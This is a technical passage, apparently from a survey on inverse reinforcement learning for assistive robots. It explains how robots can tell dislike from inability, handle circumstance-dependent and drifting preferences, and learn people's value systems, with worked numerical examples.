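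### Unwilling or unable?

Someone who never lifts their left arm above shoulder height may dislike doing it or be unable to do it. Woodworth thinks the distinction makes little difference to the robot's behaviour, since both explanations predict the same movements, but a therapist would want to know if the person can't lift the arm because their shoulder is failing.

This is right if the robot only needs to predict what the person will do, but wrong if it acts for them. Someone who dislikes having plates on the high shelf wants the robot to keep them off it, while someone who can't reach the shelf may want the robot to put them there.

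Woodworth says that to tell whether a person dislikes a movement or is unable to make it, the robot needs to see a situation in which the person would surely make it if they could. Such situations are rare, so the robot could create one by asking the person to perform a diagnostic motion and explaining why it is important. In the additive split, the request is a task with a large reward, which can outweigh a dislike but not an inability.

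A refusal is stronger evidence of inability when the request is more persuasive. If the robot initially thinks inability and dislike are equally likely, and 90% of people who can make the movement would agree to try, a refusal raises the probability of inability to 91%. If only 60% would agree, it rises to 71%. A robot shouldn't press someone to make a movement that may hurt them, so a therapist may have to approve the requests.

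A person's limits can affect the demonstration. In *I Know What You Meant*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) imagine someone using a joystick to steer a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. The person tries to keep the cup upright but spills most of the coffee. A learner that assumes the person could have spilled less will infer that they wanted to spill it.

To put numbers on this, suppose the person spills 75%, and each further quarter spilled is worth −1 to someone who wants the cup upright and +1 to someone who wants to spill. The robot starts out undecided between the two:

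| Spills the robot thinks possible | Probability that the person wanted the cup upright |
|---|---|
| 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% | 12% |
| 75% or 100% | 73% |

So the robot's conclusion depends on what it assumes the person could do. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, for a perfectly rational person, overestimating their abilities can make the robot certain of the wrong reward, while underestimating them means at worst that the robot learns nothing. Waiting for the person to reveal their limits doesn't work well, because they are trying to do their best. In one of the paper's examples, the chance of seeing the person's worst option in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%.

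Their robot instead compares each demonstration only with similar or simpler motions, such as noisier versions of it. In simulations and a user study, this method inferred people's aims better than the usual assumption that they can do anything. But because real people are imperfectly rational, underestimating what they can do can still lead to wrong inferences. For example, if someone meant to pour out three quarters of the coffee, the second row of the table would be wrong.

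### A concern that depends on circumstances

The split Y = θ + R assumes that a concern has the same weight in every task. A parent might value quiet at 2 while their baby sleeps and at 0 otherwise. If the baby sleeps during half of the observed tasks, a learner that uses a single weight for quiet will typically estimate it at about 1.

This weight is wrong in both cases. When the baby is asleep, the robot vacuums for a task reward of 1.5, but the parent loses 0.5 overall. When the baby is awake, the robot does not vacuum for a task reward of 0.5, so the parent misses out on that 0.5. A noisy-choice model can hide the problem by treating the parent as inconsistent.

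Testing the learner on tasks it wasn't fitted to can expose this, if someone sorts the errors by whether the baby was asleep. The weight is 1 too low when the baby sleeps and 1 too high when it doesn't, so the errors average zero but follow a pattern that random slips wouldn't produce. A stricter test is to fit θ only to tasks with the baby awake and then predict the tasks with the baby asleep. Neither test helps if the baby was awake throughout or if no one recorded when it slept.

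The remedy is to let the weights depend on circumstances. Woodworth gives a similar example, in which a robot should avoid noisy actions while the user is on the phone. The additive split can represent this preference if one of its features is "noise during a phone call". The cost is that the learner has more weights to infer. Ten features and five circumstances that are each either present or absent give

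- 10 weights if circumstances don't matter,
- 60 if each circumstance adds its own correction to every weight, and
- 320 if every combination of circumstances has its own weights.

At a tolerance of 0.1, increasing the number of weights from 10 to 320 raises the limit on mistakes in repeated IRL from 80 to about 2,600 for the centre-of-gravity method, and from 1,065 to about 1.35 million for the ellipsoid method. A reasonable compromise is to start with one weight per feature and add a correction only when the errors on held-out tasks depend on a particular circumstance.

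### Preferences that change

People's preferences may also drift over repeated interactions and sometimes change completely, according to Newman, Paxton and colleagues (2024) in *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration*. They simulate such drift but don't measure it in people. Armstrong and Mindermann cite survey research in which the order of the questions affected how people assessed their own values. This shows that *stated* values are unstable, but we can infer little from it about how quickly someone's aversion to noise or pain changes at home.

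Newman and colleagues' method, BLR-HAC, adapts to changes in a person's preferences as they happen. In their simulated task, a person picks up an object, the robot puts it away, and the person corrects the robot if necessary. From one correction, the robot might learn that blue dishes go on the bottom shelf. A large neural network, trained on many simulated users, provides the starting weights for a much smaller model, which updates them after each correction. BLR-HAC did about as well as continually retraining the large network, with far less computation, whether the preferences stayed the same or drifted.

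Such methods work because they count recent behaviour more than old behaviour. Suppose a weight is −1 for 100 interactions and then switches to 1. After ten more interactions, the average of all the observations is still −0.82, while an estimate that moves a fifth of the way towards each new observation has reached 0.79. But if the weight never changes, this estimate keeps fluctuating, with a standard error of a third of the noise in a single observation, compared with about a tenth for the average of 110 observations.

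A learner that estimates lasting preferences also has to distinguish a change in those preferences from a change in the person's goals. If someone takes up baking and spends more time in the kitchen, a learner that updates quickly without the new task's reward may add a preference for kitchens to θ. The robot can also influence the decisions it learns from. Newman and colleagues cite evidence that a robot's help affects people's final decisions, so someone who stops correcting the robot may have got used to its choices without preferring them.

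### Values as the lasting part

Perhaps what lasts is something more general than an aversion to noise, such as how much a person values safety or comfort. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give each value its own reward $r_j$, which measures how well an action serves that value. Agent i then acts on a weighted sum,

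$$Y_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,r_j.$$

The weights $w_{ij}$ are the agent's *value system*. The designer names the relevant values, and the learner infers what each value means in practice and how much each agent cares about it. It learns from demonstrations and from comparisons between pairs of behaviours. The researchers tested it in two simulations, one with firefighters and one with drivers choosing routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's. In the firefighter simulation, the main difficulty was learning what the values meant. In the driving simulation, it was learning the weights, because the values were correlated. If the quickest route is nearly always the cheapest too, a driver's choices hardly show whether they care about speed or cost.

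Unlike θ + R, this model has no separate task reward, so a driver's wish to reach a particular place has to come from the values or from how the environment is set up. The model also describes several agents in one domain who share the meanings of the values but weight them differently, while θ describes the preferences one person keeps from task to task.

One could combine the two models by adding a known task reward and setting θ equal to the weighted sum of values. The weights might then carry over even between very different tasks. Someone who cares twice as much about safety as about speed when cooking may do the same when driving, though safety means something different there.

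But this works only if the value rewards have comparable scales in both places. If a designer doubles the scale of the safety reward on the road, the same driving implies half the weight on safety, and the robot would wrongly infer that the person cares less about safety in a car than in the kitchen.
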